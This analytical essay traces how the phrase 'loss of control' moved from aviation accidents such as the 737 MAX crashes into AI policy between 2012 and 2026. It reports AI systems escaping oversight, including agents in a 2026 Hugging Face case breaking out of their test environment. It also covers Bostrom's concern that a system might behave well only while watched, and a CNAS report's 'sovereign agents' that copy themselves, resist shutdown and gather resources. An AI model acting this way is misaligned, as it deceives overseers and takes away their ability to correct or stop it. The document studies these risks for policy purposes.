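The order of events suggests that pilots are not to blame for most losses of control. *Aircraft Loss of Control* (Belcastro, 2015) gave preliminary results for 275 accidents and incidents between 1996 and 2010. Inappropriate action or inaction by the crew contributed to 58 per cent of them, but came first in only 42 cases. Crews more often erred after another problem, such as an equipment failure or bad weather.

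### The Boeing 737 MAX

On Air France 447, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots did not recognize that the aircraft had stalled. In the two 737 MAX crashes, the automated flight control software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to erroneous sensor readings.

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and these tended to push the nose up at high angles of attack. Boeing added software called MCAS, which countered this by tilting the horizontal tail to push the nose down. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time. If the pilot corrected the movement with the electric trim switches, MCAS paused, but it could act again five seconds after the pilot stopped. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manuals.

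On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. The reading falsely indicated an impending stall, so MCAS pushed the nose down. The captain raised it and MCAS pushed it down again, more than 20 times. The captain then handed the controls to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter, and the nose dropped further with each cycle. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea within 12 minutes of take-off, killing all 189 people aboard. A different crew had encountered the same fault in the same aircraft the evening before. They had cut the power to the tail's electric motor, trimmed by hand and landed safely.

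Boeing and the US regulator then told pilots to use those cut-out switches. On 10 March 2019, a sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 failed just after take-off, and MCAS again pushed the nose down. The crew cut the power as instructed. The engines were still close to take-off thrust, and the aircraft was flying so fast that the pilots could not turn the manual wheel against the force of the air. They switched the power back on, apparently to use the electric trim. MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people aboard.

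Regulators around the world grounded the MAX. The redesigned software compares both sensors, acts only once for each high reading, and never moves the tail further than the pilot can counter with the control column.

In each crash, two controllers gave the aircraft opposite commands, and the controller with false information had more power over the tail. Unlike the Air France crew, who never properly understood their stall, these crews knew that the nose was dropping, but they could not stop it for long. Macedo and colleagues conclude that systems that step in to prevent the early stages of a loss of control can cause an accident instead.

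The two crashes also expose a weakness in the accident category. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) lists each fatal accident only under the main category CAST assigned to it. For eastern and southern Africa, it shows one fatal accident in ten years, with 157 deaths, under component failure, which must be the Ethiopian crash. For Asia and the Pacific, it shows no fatal component failures and two fatal losses of control, one of which is evidently Lion Air. So the same software, acting on false readings from the same kind of sensor, produced accidents in two different categories.

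### Deaths since 2016

Boeing counts 31 fatal accidents to large commercial jets between 2016 and 2025, which killed 1,115 people aboard. Loss of control accounts for six of the accidents and 428 of the deaths, more than any other category. The next largest totals are 179 deaths in a single accident involving birds and 160 in three component failures.

These totals depend heavily on how CAST classified the MAX crashes. Loss of control would account for 585 deaths, over half of the total, if CAST had put both crashes in that category, and 239, about a fifth, if it had put both under component failure. Boeing leaves out accidents whose cause is still undetermined, including the June 2025 crash of Air India flight 171.

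IATA, the airlines' trade association, counts differently, including turboprops and the Air India crash, which killed 241 people aboard. In March 2026 it reported 51 accidents in 2025, eight of them fatal, with 394 deaths aboard. None of the 51 accidents was a loss of control in flight. The only earlier year in which IATA recorded no such accidents was 2020, when the pandemic had grounded much of the world's fleet, whereas airlines made 38.7 million flights in 2025.

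One year without a loss-of-control accident is weak evidence of a lasting change, because these accidents are so rare. If the true average were two a year, about one year in seven would have none by chance. If it were one a year, more than one year in three would have none.

### Training, stall protection and shared data

The industry's remedies fall mainly under training, cockpit technology and the exchange of information. Training had been part of the problem because, for years, instructors taught pilots to recover from a stall with as little loss of height as possible. The Flight Safety Foundation has called this the exact opposite of what instructors should emphasise, since it encouraged pilots to keep pulling back when they needed to lower the nose. Pilots are now taught to reduce the angle of attack first and accept the loss of height. They also train for upsets they rarely meet in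 normal flying, such as a stall that develops on autopilot, unreliable speed readings, and a roll too slow for the crew to feel.

The Flight Safety Foundation reported in 2012 that an international committee was drawing up training plans. Change took years to reach crews, and a 2013 US rule gave airlines until March 2019 to add full stalls and upset recovery to simulator training.

Technology can warn pilots or limit what they do. Many older aircraft call out "bank angle" when they roll too far, which does not help a disoriented pilot decide which way to roll. Newer systems say "roll right" and show a red arrow. Others warn of low speed or stop the aircraft from trimming itself towards a stall. CAST's specialists estimated that the manufacturers' best available technologies could in theory have removed 60 per cent of the problems in the accidents they studied, but warned that some might not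 be in wide use until 2035. NASA has tested a more active system, according to Belcastro's summary. It counts how many of Wilborn and Foster's envelopes an aircraft is leaving and adjusts the limits on the controls before the count reaches three. In simulator tests, it did not appear to hinder a pilot in normal flight.

Shared data made the other remedies possible, because no airline has enough accidents of its own to learn from. CAST's team could compare crashes in Cameroon and Venezuela because governments had published reports on them. Airlines also monitor recorded data from ordinary flights to catch crews' departures from procedures before anything goes wrong. Accident reporting still has large gaps. IATA found that only 63 per cent of the accident reports due from states for 2019 to 2023 had been completed as international rules require, and only 19 per cent in Africa.

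### How much credit the remedies deserve

Fatal losses of control have become rarer. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Recovery Program* gives Boeing's figures for 2001 to 2010, which can be compared with those for the latest decade.

| Large commercial jets | 2001–2010 | 2016–2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal losses of control | 20 | 6 | Down 70% |
| All other fatal accidents | 67 | 25 | Down 63% |
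| Loss of control as a share of fatal accidents | 23% | 19% | Down 4 points |
| Deaths aboard in losses of control | 1,756 | 428 | Down 76% |

The second row shows that fatal accidents of other kinds fell almost as fast, although remedies such as upset training and stall protection do little to prevent a runway collision or a fire. If loss-of-control accidents had fallen only as fast as the others, the latest decade would have had seven or eight instead of six. A difference of one or two could easily be luck, or a result of how CAST classified the accidents. Most of the fall therefore probably comes from general improvements in safety, such as newer aircraft, more reliable equipment and better-run airlines. Some of the remedies, especially shared data, may have contributed to those improvements too.

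The timing also suggests that the newer remedies were not the main cause of the decline. The Aviation Safety Network, a public database, recorded ten losses of control in 2013 but only two to four in each of the next four years. American airlines did not yet have to provide the new training then, and much of the technology was years from wide use.

The effort to prevent controlled flight into terrain is a better-documented success. Rosenkrans reports that safety specialists credit warning technology and training with halving such accidents over 20 years. One device could prevent many of these accidents because they had one main pattern, in which the crew did not know the ground was close. Snow said in 2014 that there had been only "a little bit of progress" on loss of control, partly because its causes were too varied for a single alerting system to fix. The category groups accidents by what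 happened to the aircraft, so it can include both accidents in which a pilot stalls a sound airliner and accidents in which software keeps pushing the nose down. Better stall training would help prevent the first kind but would do little about the second.

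## How the phrase reached AI policy, 2012 to 2026

Airlines and accident investigators had shared a definition of loss of control for about a decade when researchers, drawing on other fields, began to write at length about controlling advanced AI. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford University published *Thinking Inside the Box*, a paper on how to control an "oracle", an AI system that only answers questions. They feared that even an isolated oracle might have flawed motives and talk its keepers into releasing it. In November of that year the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, which had little in common with the paper beyond the word "control". In the directive, "loss of control" mainly meant that an enemy or a hacker had taken over a weapon.

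### The control problem in Bostrom and Russell

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) made "the control problem" the usual name for the researchers' worry about how people who build a machine much more intelligent than themselves can make sure that it does what they want. Bostrom took the framework from economics, where a principal-agent problem arises whenever one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) whose interests may differ. An AI project contains two such problems. Its sponsors have to make sure that the developers serve the sponsors' interests, which they can do with contracts, audits and the threat of dismissal. The developers then have to make sure that the system they have built serves their own interests. The usual methods may fail with the system, because one with different goals would have reason to behave well while it was weak and closely watched, and to stop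 once it was strong enough to resist.

Bostrom divided the possible solutions into two groups. Capability control limits what the system can do. Developers can confine it, reward it for cooperating, restrict its abilities, or install tripwires that shut it down if it shows signs of danger. Some of these measures resemble the locks and alarms around a nuclear weapon. Motivation selection shapes what the system wants, and it has no counterpart for a warhead, which has no motives. Bostrom considered capability controls temporary aids at best and thought the lasting solution had to lie in the system's motives.

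Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, used the word "control" in the subtitle of *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* (2019). He cites control engineering as an example of a mistake that AI researchers also make. In what he calls the standard model, people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine pursues it as well as it can. In control theory, designers likewise write down a cost function and the controller minimises it. Russell quotes Wiener's warning about the purposes people give machines, and argues that people will never manage to write down everything they want from a powerful machine.

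His alternative is a machine that is unsure what people want. In one example, a robot is deciding whether to book a hotel for its owner, and estimates that the booking's value to her is equally likely to lie anywhere between −40 and +60. If the robot books at once, the average value is +10. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it proposes the booking and leaves her free to switch it off, there is a 60 per cent chance that she lets it go ahead, with an average value of 30, and otherwise the value is 0. The overall average is then 0.6 × 30 = 18, so this is the robot's best option. A robot that was certain of the booking's value would gain nothing by asking. The argument weakens if the owner often chooses wrongly, or if the robot becomes confident too soon.

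Both writers treat control over machines of this kind as something people have yet to achieve, whereas "loss of control" suggests that they already have it.

In October 2016 the White House report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* described a dystopian vision of machines beyond humanity's ability "to understand or control". It concluded that such long-term concerns should have little impact on current policy.

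### Danzig's *Technology Roulette*

In May 2018 Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, made "loss of control" the subject of a report for the American security community, *Technology Roulette: Managing Loss of Control as Many Militaries Pursue Technological Superiority*. Its publisher, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), is a Washington think tank that had already published Scharre's 2016 paper on losing effective control of autonomous weapons. Danzig widened the question from a single weapon to AI, synthetic biology and autonomous systems.

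Danzig argued that experience with nuclear weapons, aviation and digital information systems should inform efforts to control the new technologies. From that experience, he expected complex, opaque, novel and interactive technologies to produce accidents, sabotage and emergent effects (behaviour that arises from interactions and that nobody designed). He concluded that America's security agencies and armed forces would "lose control" of their own creations more than once and for more than one reason.

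Danzig's argument was uncomfortable for its readers because he expected progress towards technological superiority to increase the risk of accidents. The United States sought superiority partly to deter its enemies, but deterrence reduces deliberate attacks, not accidents. New technologies also spread soon after their invention, often to countries with lower safety standards and less money to spend on safety. Each new owner adds systems that can interact with everyone else's. Danzig thought that nobody could reliably estimate how large the risk was, and he saw no apparent way to eliminate it or even to stop it growing.

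Danzig uses "loss of control" broadly, to cover both sabotage, which belongs to the security manager's sense, and accidents, which belong to the engineer's. Danzig also expected losses of control to happen repeatedly, which implies that people would usually recover from them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term for cases in which recovery is extremely costly or impossible, so Danzig's near-certain prediction does not extend to that kind of disaster.

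Danzig judged keeping "humans in the loop" to be "of little and declining benefit". He explained why in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Why A 'Human In The Loop' Can't Control AI*. Modern commanders see most of a battle on screens, after computers have collected and combined the data. A person who receives all the facts from a machine cannot independently check it. The article imagines an AI system that wrongly attributes a North Korean attack on the US electrical grid to Russia. A person would still decide whether to retaliate, but would be considering the wrong country as the target.

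The article uses Air France 447 and the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 to illustrate the partnership of people and machines, bringing aviation and military cases together in an argument about AI. Danzig's own example of a larger failure was the outbreak of war in 1914. Germany had planned its mobilisation in such detail that when the Kaiser asked to fight Russia alone, his generals told him that changing the plan would throw the army into chaos. However, General von Staab, who had run the army's railway section, later wrote a book arguing that the trains could have gone east. If Staab was right, the Kaiser lost control because his advisers wrongly believed that the plan could not change, and better information would have restored his control.

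Danzig took the protections around nuclear weapons, from physical locks to arms control, as his model. But he thought nuclear weapons had been easier to contain than AI would be, because they cannot think for themselves, copy themselves or change their own controlling code. Armed forces also depend on computers for nearly everything they know, whereas nuclear weapons are only weapons and, as Breaking Defense noted, are not a tool for deciding whether to use them.

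The accidents at Goldsboro and Minot make this comparison more worrying, since they show how often people failed even in the easier case. But the comparison is about containment and is little help in judging how bad a single failure would be. Unlike a nuclear explosion, many of an AI system's errors can be corrected once people notice them.

Danzig expected failures, so he argued that armed forces should plan for the consequences of accidents and design systems from the start so that people can limit the damage and recover. He cited the insecurity of digital systems as evidence that restoring control once people depend on a technology is very expensive and perhaps impossible. He also favoured built-in off switches like the one in Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme and was set to shut down after a certain time. Because an accident abroad could harm Americans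 too, he wanted the United States to help even its opponents control what they built, through shared reporting systems, contingency plans and treaties.

The report reproduces a checklist that Jason Matheny, then the director of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, used before starting a programme. Its questions include how long a rival nation or a terrorist group would need to turn the technology into a weapon, and whether the United States would regret having developed it if somebody leaked, stole or copied it. Others cover misinterpretation by foreign intelligence services, the chance to develop defences first, design features that would make copying harder, and the use of outside critics. Although the report is about loss of control, its practical tool for officials deals mainly with losing a technology to somebody else. All the questions concern what people might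 do with the technology, and none covers the possibility that it might act against its owner's wishes by itself.

Danzig's audience included people with the power to act on his advice. According to CNAS, General James Cartwright, a former vice chair of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and a programme manager from IARPA spoke at the launch. Matheny later became head of RAND, a research organisation whose European arm published a study of loss of control emergencies for the British government in July 2025. This connection between people does not establish that they passed the phrase on, and the British government had already been using it for almost two years when the study was published.

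### The British summit papers of 2023

British officials first described the risk in terms of alignment. The National AI Strategy of September 2021 said the government took seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning a system as capable as a person in most fields but without the aims its makers intended. In 2023 the government began using "loss of control" instead.

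The phrase had become more prominent in the meantime. In March 2023 thousands of people, including Elon Musk and many AI researchers, signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. CFR's *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control* quotes the letter's description of an "out-of-control race" between laboratories. The letter also included the question, "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" It applied the words to a race between companies and to the future of humanity, which is very different from how pilots and engineers use them.

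In September 2023 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published an introduction to the AI Safety Summit, which Britain was to host at Bletchley Park in November. The paper listed misuse and loss of control as the two kinds of risk the summit would focus on. Misuse meant that people might use AI to help them attack others, for example with biological weapons or by hacking. Loss of control risks could come from advanced systems that people would want to align with their values and intentions.

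Listing misuse separately from loss of control settled an ambiguity in the older security documents. In Directive 3000.09, "loss of control" included an enemy taking over a machine. Under the separate headings, the actions of hostile people fell mainly under misuse, while loss of control covered harm that arose from the system or from people's reliance on it. This made clear that control could be lost without anyone else gaining it. The two categories still overlapped, since a person can deliberately build a system that escapes control.

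A longer discussion paper, *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI*, followed in October. It described two routes to loss of control. People might hand more and more important decisions to AI because of economic and geopolitical pressure, or AI systems might actively seek influence and reduce human control. The paper acknowledged that experts disputed the second route. It based its case on AI researchers' arguments and did not say the term came from engineering, aviation or nuclear policy. On 24 October, shortly before its publication, Yoshua Bengio and other leading researchers had released a paper warning that people might irreversibly lose control of autonomous systems.

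The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, used the phrase in its ordinary sense in a speech on 26 October. He warned that in the most unlikely but extreme cases, "humanity could lose control of AI completely". He added that people did not need to lose sleep over it. One round table on the summit's first day was titled "Risks from Loss of Control over Frontier AI", and others covered misuse and unpredictable advances.

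The summit's main diplomatic text, the Bletchley Declaration, used different wording. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that substantial risks might come from intentional misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The declaration kept the British pairing of control and alignment but did not refer to anyone losing control. "Issues of control" commits signatories to less than "loss of control" would, which may be why it was easier to agree on.

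A recital (an explanatory paragraph) of the EU's AI Act of 2024 repeats the declaration's phrase about misuse and issues of control almost exactly. The wording clearly came from the declaration, and neither text relied on a definition from an older field. The code of practice that followed in July 2025 used and defined "loss of control".

The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, which the summit's participants had commissioned, appeared in January 2025. It classed loss of control as a risk from malfunctions, alongside unreliable products and biased results. This category sounds like engineering, but officials trace the concern to the history of computing. The House of Lords Library, which briefs members of the British Parliament's upper house, dates it to "the early days of computer science" and cites Turing and the 2025 report.

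### From the State Department to MI5

In 2022 the US State Department commissioned Gladstone AI, a small American company, to study the security risks of advanced AI. *Defense in Depth*, the resulting report, became public in March 2024. It also divided the danger into misuse, which it called weaponisation, and loss of control, which it attributed to a failure to align highly capable systems. It argued that such systems might behave adversarially toward humans by default if developers kept using current methods.

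Gladstone borrowed more visibly from older fields than the British papers had. "Defence in depth" is a principle of military planning and nuclear safety, under which several independent barriers stand between a hazard and the public so that no single failure is fatal. The report also compared the effect of advanced AI on global security to the introduction of nuclear weapons, and recommended legal limits on the computing power used to train a model. It drew on older fields for its remedies and for the scale of the danger, but its meaning of "loss of control" came from AI research. The report carried a notice that it did not represent the views of the State Department or the government, so it is evidence that a US agency paid for this analysis, but not that the agency agreed with it.

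In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute, launched at the Bletchley summit, the AI Security Institute. According to the House of Lords Library, the new name was meant to reflect a "focus on serious AI risks with security implications". The examples in the announcement were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, all of which involve human offenders. Work on loss of control nevertheless continued under two teams. The alignment team funds research on making AI systems pursue what people intend. The control team designs procedures meant to keep a system from undermining people even if alignment fails, such as having one AI system flag suspicious behaviour for a person to inspect. This division closely follows Bostrom's distinction between motivation selection and capability control, though the institute's versions are more practical.

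Some government texts describe people losing control of AI, while others describe an AI system evading control. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 used the second wording when it listed the capabilities that would subject a model to special reporting. So did the ministers' statement at the next international summit, in Seoul in May 2024. On 29 September 2025 California's governor signed SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, which uses both wordings. The same day, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in Congress. In October Sir Ken McCallum, the director general of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, raised the subject in his annual speech on threats.

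| Date | Text | Words used |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | US executive order | "evasion of human control or oversight" |
| May 2024 | Seoul ministerial statement | "evade human oversight" |
| September 2025 | SB 53, definition of catastrophic risk | "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" |
| September 2025 | SB 53, list of incidents to report | "loss of control of a frontier model" |
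| September 2025 | Hawley–Blumenthal bill | "loss-of-control scenario" |
| October 2025 | MI5 speech | "evade human oversight and control" |

To find that a system has evaded control, an official would have to identify something the system did. But people can lose control without any such act, for example by relying on a system they no longer understand. The British discussion paper had described this passive kind of loss of control, which the "evade" wording leaves out.

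SB 53 does not define "loss of control". It requires developers to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, which is a much lower threshold than human extinction. The law lists the theft or unauthorised alteration of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) as a separate kind of incident. Like the British papers, it keeps the AI meaning of the phrase separate from the one in information security.

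The Hawley–Blumenthal bill defines the term very broadly, to cover a system that behaves contrary to its instructions, breaks its operators' rules, pursues different goals from theirs or subverts attempts to shut it down. A coding assistant that ignored an instruction could meet this definition, and could also meet the EU's definition if that is read alone. The bill would put the Department of Energy, which also looks after the country's nuclear warheads, in charge of testing advanced systems. That would give the work to people familiar with nuclear risks, but the bill's definition contains nothing specifically nuclear.

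Two months later, Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research published *The Loss of Control Playbook*, which set out their three grades of severity. It opens with this growing interest among legislators. Apollo complained that policymakers had to act without an agreed definition of the phrase.

McCallum's speech is the best-known example of a security service taking up the subject. The Independent reported him as saying that MI5 had spent more than a century out-innovating its "human – sometimes inhuman – adversaries". He said it now also needed to consider autonomous AI systems that might escape human oversight. He added that he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios", and that AI might never "mean" anyone harm, but that it would be reckless to ignore its potential to cause it.

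The introduction includes AI systems among a series of adversaries, and "evade" naturally describes a spy avoiding surveillance. McCallum's remark about meaning harm then removes the hostile intent that a security service usually looks for. He cited neither engineering nor nuclear weapons. His wording resembles that of the executive order and the Seoul statement, so it may come from earlier AI policy as easily as from counter-espionage.

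In a briefing for a January 2026 debate, the House of Lords Library told members that MI5 had included loss of control among potential future threats. The phrase is the Library's own and does not appear in the passage it quotes from McCallum, MI5's director. The debate was on a question from Lord Fairfax, who had quoted McCallum's own words. The minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, had meanwhile said that many experts took loss of control seriously and that it deserved close attention. A reader of the briefing could easily conclude that MI5 had adopted the term, when others had applied it to McCallum's remarks.

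### Agencies and strategies that used other words

Many official texts on AI and security do not use the phrase "loss of control", but some describe the same danger in other words. In his National Security Memorandum of October 2024, President Biden directed the US AI Safety Institute to test whether models could "autonomously carry out malicious behavior" and automate the development of other dangerous models. Those tests would help to detect a potential loss of control, although the instruction mentions only capabilities.

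Other texts narrowed the list of dangers. The Trump administration renamed the US institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and directed it towards "demonstrable risks", such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. A month later, *America's AI Action Plan* named cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction as areas where powerful models might threaten national security. The plan also called for research into AI "control", interpretability and robustness. Control here is a technical quality to improve, as it might be in an aircraft programme. The plan presents the research as a way to make AI dependable enough for defence.

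The American armed forces have dropped the phrase from one important text and have no settled replacement. In its 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon replaced "loss of control" with a reference to interference by unauthorised parties. In its AI strategy of January 2026, it told staff that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed "the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy does not explain "alignment", which could refer to agreement between offices or to the aims of a machine. If it means the latter, the sentence implies that the Pentagon accepts some misalignment for the sake of speed.

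The White House's cyber strategy of March 2026 also emphasizes adoption. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* quotes the strategy's promise to "rapidly adopt and promote agentic AI" to defend networks and disrupt those of opponents. The promise includes the word "securely" but doesn't address what happens if the agents stop obeying.

In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems, two members of Congress, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, as DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reported. The term "kill switch" is plainer than "loss of control" and refers to the remedy instead of the risk. It also recalls Turing's suggestion of turning off the power.

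Some security specialists object to the language of lost control. Leah Siskind, a former deputy director of the AI Corps at the US Department of Homeland Security, did so in *When It Comes to AI, Why Is 'Out of Control' the Goal?* (The National Interest, 2026). She pointed out that in the Hugging Face case, people had reduced the models' safety limits for the test, designed the environment they escaped from, and given them a tool that could reach the internet. "AI models are not forces of nature," she wrote. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson made a similar complaint about the UN panel, but Siskind comes from the security field, which supposedly favors the phrase.

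The objection makes a fair point about responsibility, but calling something a loss of control need not excuse anybody. Pilots and missile crews also lose control because of decisions that designers made years earlier, and investigators can describe the loss and still blame the designers.

### Warning reports and summits in 2026

By 2026 some writers were connecting the AI phrase with the methods of intelligence work. In a February report on warning signs, written for security readers, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) said AI loss of control could appear as "safety failures, data compromise, or unauthorized autonomous behavior". The list includes both data breaches, which are the information security meaning, and the behaviour of the AI system. IST's *Q&A* (2026) described loss of control as models departing from "authorized constraints" until a human operator can no longer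 prevent or limit the results. Security officials would use the words "authorized" and "operator" every day. IST's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026) reported that the institute had also begun a survey of how such officials regard the risk.

CNAS returned to the subject in late October 2026 with *Sovereign Agents*, subtitled "The Pathway to Irreversible Loss of Control". Euronews' *Beyond rogue AI, new 'sovereign agents' could evade every kill switch* (2026) summarized the report as a warning about agents that never stop, in contrast to agents that go wrong during a task. *Guilty On Two Counts* (Hermes, 2026), a blog post that an AI agent wrote after reading the report, gives a more detailed summary. According to the post, persistent and sovereign agents both run outside human control, but a persistent agent pursues a fixed goal with an end, while a sovereign agent pursues its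 own survival indefinitely.

The same summary lists seven capabilities. An agent that can keep itself running on computers and revise its own goals has minimal sovereignty. Expanded sovereignty adds the abilities to acquire resources, multiply, coordinate with other agents, resist being shut down and improve itself. Most of these capabilities reduce people's control over the agent by making it harder to stop. For instance, if it has copies on many computers, no single switch can shut them all down.

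Hyperdimensional's earlier essay *On the Loose* shows why the distinction mattered after the summer's incidents. It observed that the agents in the Hugging Face case were still running on OpenAI's computers, so as a last resort someone could have physically unplugged them. The agents had not copied their weights or looked for other computers to run on. The essay concluded that they were rogue but not truly sovereign.

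According to Hermes, the CNAS report proposed a public-private body modeled on the Conficker Working Group, in which companies and internet authorities cooperated from 2009 against a computer worm that had infected millions of machines. The analogy is close in that a worm also spreads without instructions from its maker, but a worm cannot revise its goals. Between 2016 and 2026, CNAS published Scharre on weapons that operators cannot correct in time, Danzig on accidents that a whole security establishment should expect, and a report on agents over which people may never regain control. CNAS is the clearest example of an institution that extended the phrase from military technology to advanced AI, while the meaning grew more severe.

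Chinese AI policy also used the phrase. The first *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which a Chinese standards committee published in September 2024, warned of AI becoming uncontrollable and trying to seize control from humans. The second version, published a year later, made preventing loss of control one of its principles. The Chinese word, *shikong*, is the everyday term for a car or a situation that is out of control, so Chinese officials need not have learned it from American weapons policy.

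Private groups used this common ground to promote talks between the two governments. Two weeks before Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, Steven Kelly of IST travelled to China with Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network and Karson Elmgren of the research institute IAPS. IST published their account under a title that called AI's biggest risk a "common cause". Beall had co-written the Gladstone report, so he contributed to both an American and a diplomatic use of the idea.

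The governments themselves chose more positive words. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump spoke afterwards of "joint guardrails", while China, in its account, called for keeping AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, December 2026).

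"Under human control" resembles the wording Presidents Biden and Xi used about nuclear weapons in 2024, but it now applied to AI in general. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a narrower agreement between the leaders, that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America (November 2026), no written statement after the talks included that agreement.

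## Whether the familiar wording helped security agencies accept the risk

By 2026, security officials in several countries took seriously the possibility that AI systems could escape human control. The phrase "loss of control" may have helped, because it sounded like a problem they already managed. But anyone who likes this idea can make almost any official statement fit it, so a fair test has to set out in advance what would count against it. Accepting the risk here means giving it attention, staff or money, whether or not an agency uses the phrase. If the older meanings helped, then:

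- Security officials should explain the AI risk through those meanings, for example by comparing a misaligned system to a missing warhead or a stalled aircraft.
- Agencies that handle nuclear weapons, aircraft, troops or secret data should have adopted the phrase earlier than other agencies.
- The same officials should find the same warning less convincing in other words, such as "misalignment" or "rogue AI".

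The third prediction is the most informative because the other two could hold even if the familiar wording didn't help persuade anyone. An official might compare AI with nuclear weapons only after something else had convinced them, and an agency might adopt a phrase early because one well-connected employee liked it.

### How officials and advocates explain the risk

Some advocates rely on familiarity. In February 2026 IST published an interview with the researchers behind its report on AI warning signs. The researchers had borrowed "indications and warning", a method intelligence services use to watch for agreed signs of an attack. Ritika Verma, one of the researchers, called it "a familiar framework" that would help policymakers ask the right questions. However, she was explaining the choice of method, and nobody in the interview explained the choice of the phrase "loss of control".

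Verma's colleague Steven Kelly took almost the opposite approach. Kelly told the same readers that AI loss of control was "something unprecedented", because the technology could undermine human agency whichever country built it. To treat it as a security matter, Kelly broadened national security to include people's ability to direct their own future. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Risk Barometer*, the project behind its 2026 survey, began from the premise that security leaders and AI researchers "aren't speaking the same language" about AI risks. That premise suggests that a shared phrase had not already brought the two groups together, though people can share a phrase and mean different things by it.

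Ministers have mostly appealed to authority. Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference in 2025 that losing oversight and control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". In the passage that advocates quote, he cited the *International AI Safety Report* and made no comparison with weapons or aircraft. In a Lords debate in January 2026, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026), the government's spokesman Lord Leong relied on the head of MI5, whose recent remarks he said showed AI to be "more than just a technical matter".

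*What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* is the most detailed account of persuading politicians. Its author, García Martínez, works for ControlAI, a British campaign group, and briefed the lawmakers between late 2024 and May 2025. García Martínez advises advocates who raise loss of control to cite authorities that already acknowledge it, including Kyle, and to compare AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, which companies must show to be safe before the public uses them. Lawmakers usually understood the comparison, but García Martínez warns that the conversation could turn to bridges or aircraft and use up a short meeting. The aircraft comparison was about proving safety and did not draw on what pilots mean by losing control.

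Familiar wording can also make a warning less persuasive. ExecutiveGov, a news site on the US government, reported that an advisory board had urged the State Department to keep its position on the language of "human control". American delegations had objected to the word "control" in talks on autonomous weapons, so a diplomat with that experience might see a warning about AI as a step towards restricting American arms. Leah Siskind, the former homeland security official who criticised "out of control" language in The National Interest, saw it as an excuse. She compared AI executives to Chicken Little, except that they also manufacture the falling acorns.

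On the public evidence, the first prediction mostly fails. The clearest exception is Danzig, the former Navy secretary, who argued at length from the examples of nuclear weapons and aviation in his 2018 report on losing control of military technologies. Private briefings may contain many more such comparisons.

### Who adopted the phrase first

Danzig's report is also a problem for the hypothesis. It presented "loss of control" to the American security community in familiar terms, but the phrase did not come into wide official use. The Pentagon removed it from its directive on autonomous weapons in 2023, the same year the British government adopted it for AI.

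In Britain, the science and technology department adopted the phrase early. According to the House of Lords Library, it also set up a Central AI Risk Function in autumn 2023, which coordinates work on AI risks including loss of control. MI5's director general raised the subject two years later. If a background in weapons or secrets made the phrase attractive, MI5 should have taken it up before the department did.

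The State Department is a partial exception. It has long experience with arms control, and it commissioned the Gladstone study, which listed loss of control as one of two main dangers. According to VentureBeat, work began in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, and involved conversations with more than 200 people, including national security officials from several countries. The date suggests that some officials were interested before the public was. But the phrase "loss of control" could have come from the department, from Gladstone or from the AI researchers Gladstone consulted.

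The failure of 2018 shows only that familiar words are not enough by themselves. AI systems at that time could do little without people, so officials had few reasons to worry about them escaping. The words might still have helped once the systems became more capable. That possibility is harder to refute, because any effect of the wording is hard to separate from the effects of everything else that changed.

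| Possible cause | Evidence for it | Evidence against it, or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger models | US policy became more cautious in June 2026, after the release of Claude Mythos | The State Department commissioned its study before ChatGPT |
| The 2023 summit | British official use began with the summit papers | The summit's declaration avoided the phrase, and the Pentagon did not take it up |
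| Personal networks | A few people link CNAS, IARPA, RAND, Gladstone and IST | No public record shows one of them persuading an agency |
| The incidents of 2026 | Members of Congress proposed a "kill switch" law in the same month as the Hugging Face disclosure | SB 53, the MI5 speech and the June directives all came earlier |
| Familiar wording | Danzig and IST used older ideas to reach security readers | The phrase had the same older meanings in 2018, when few officials responded |

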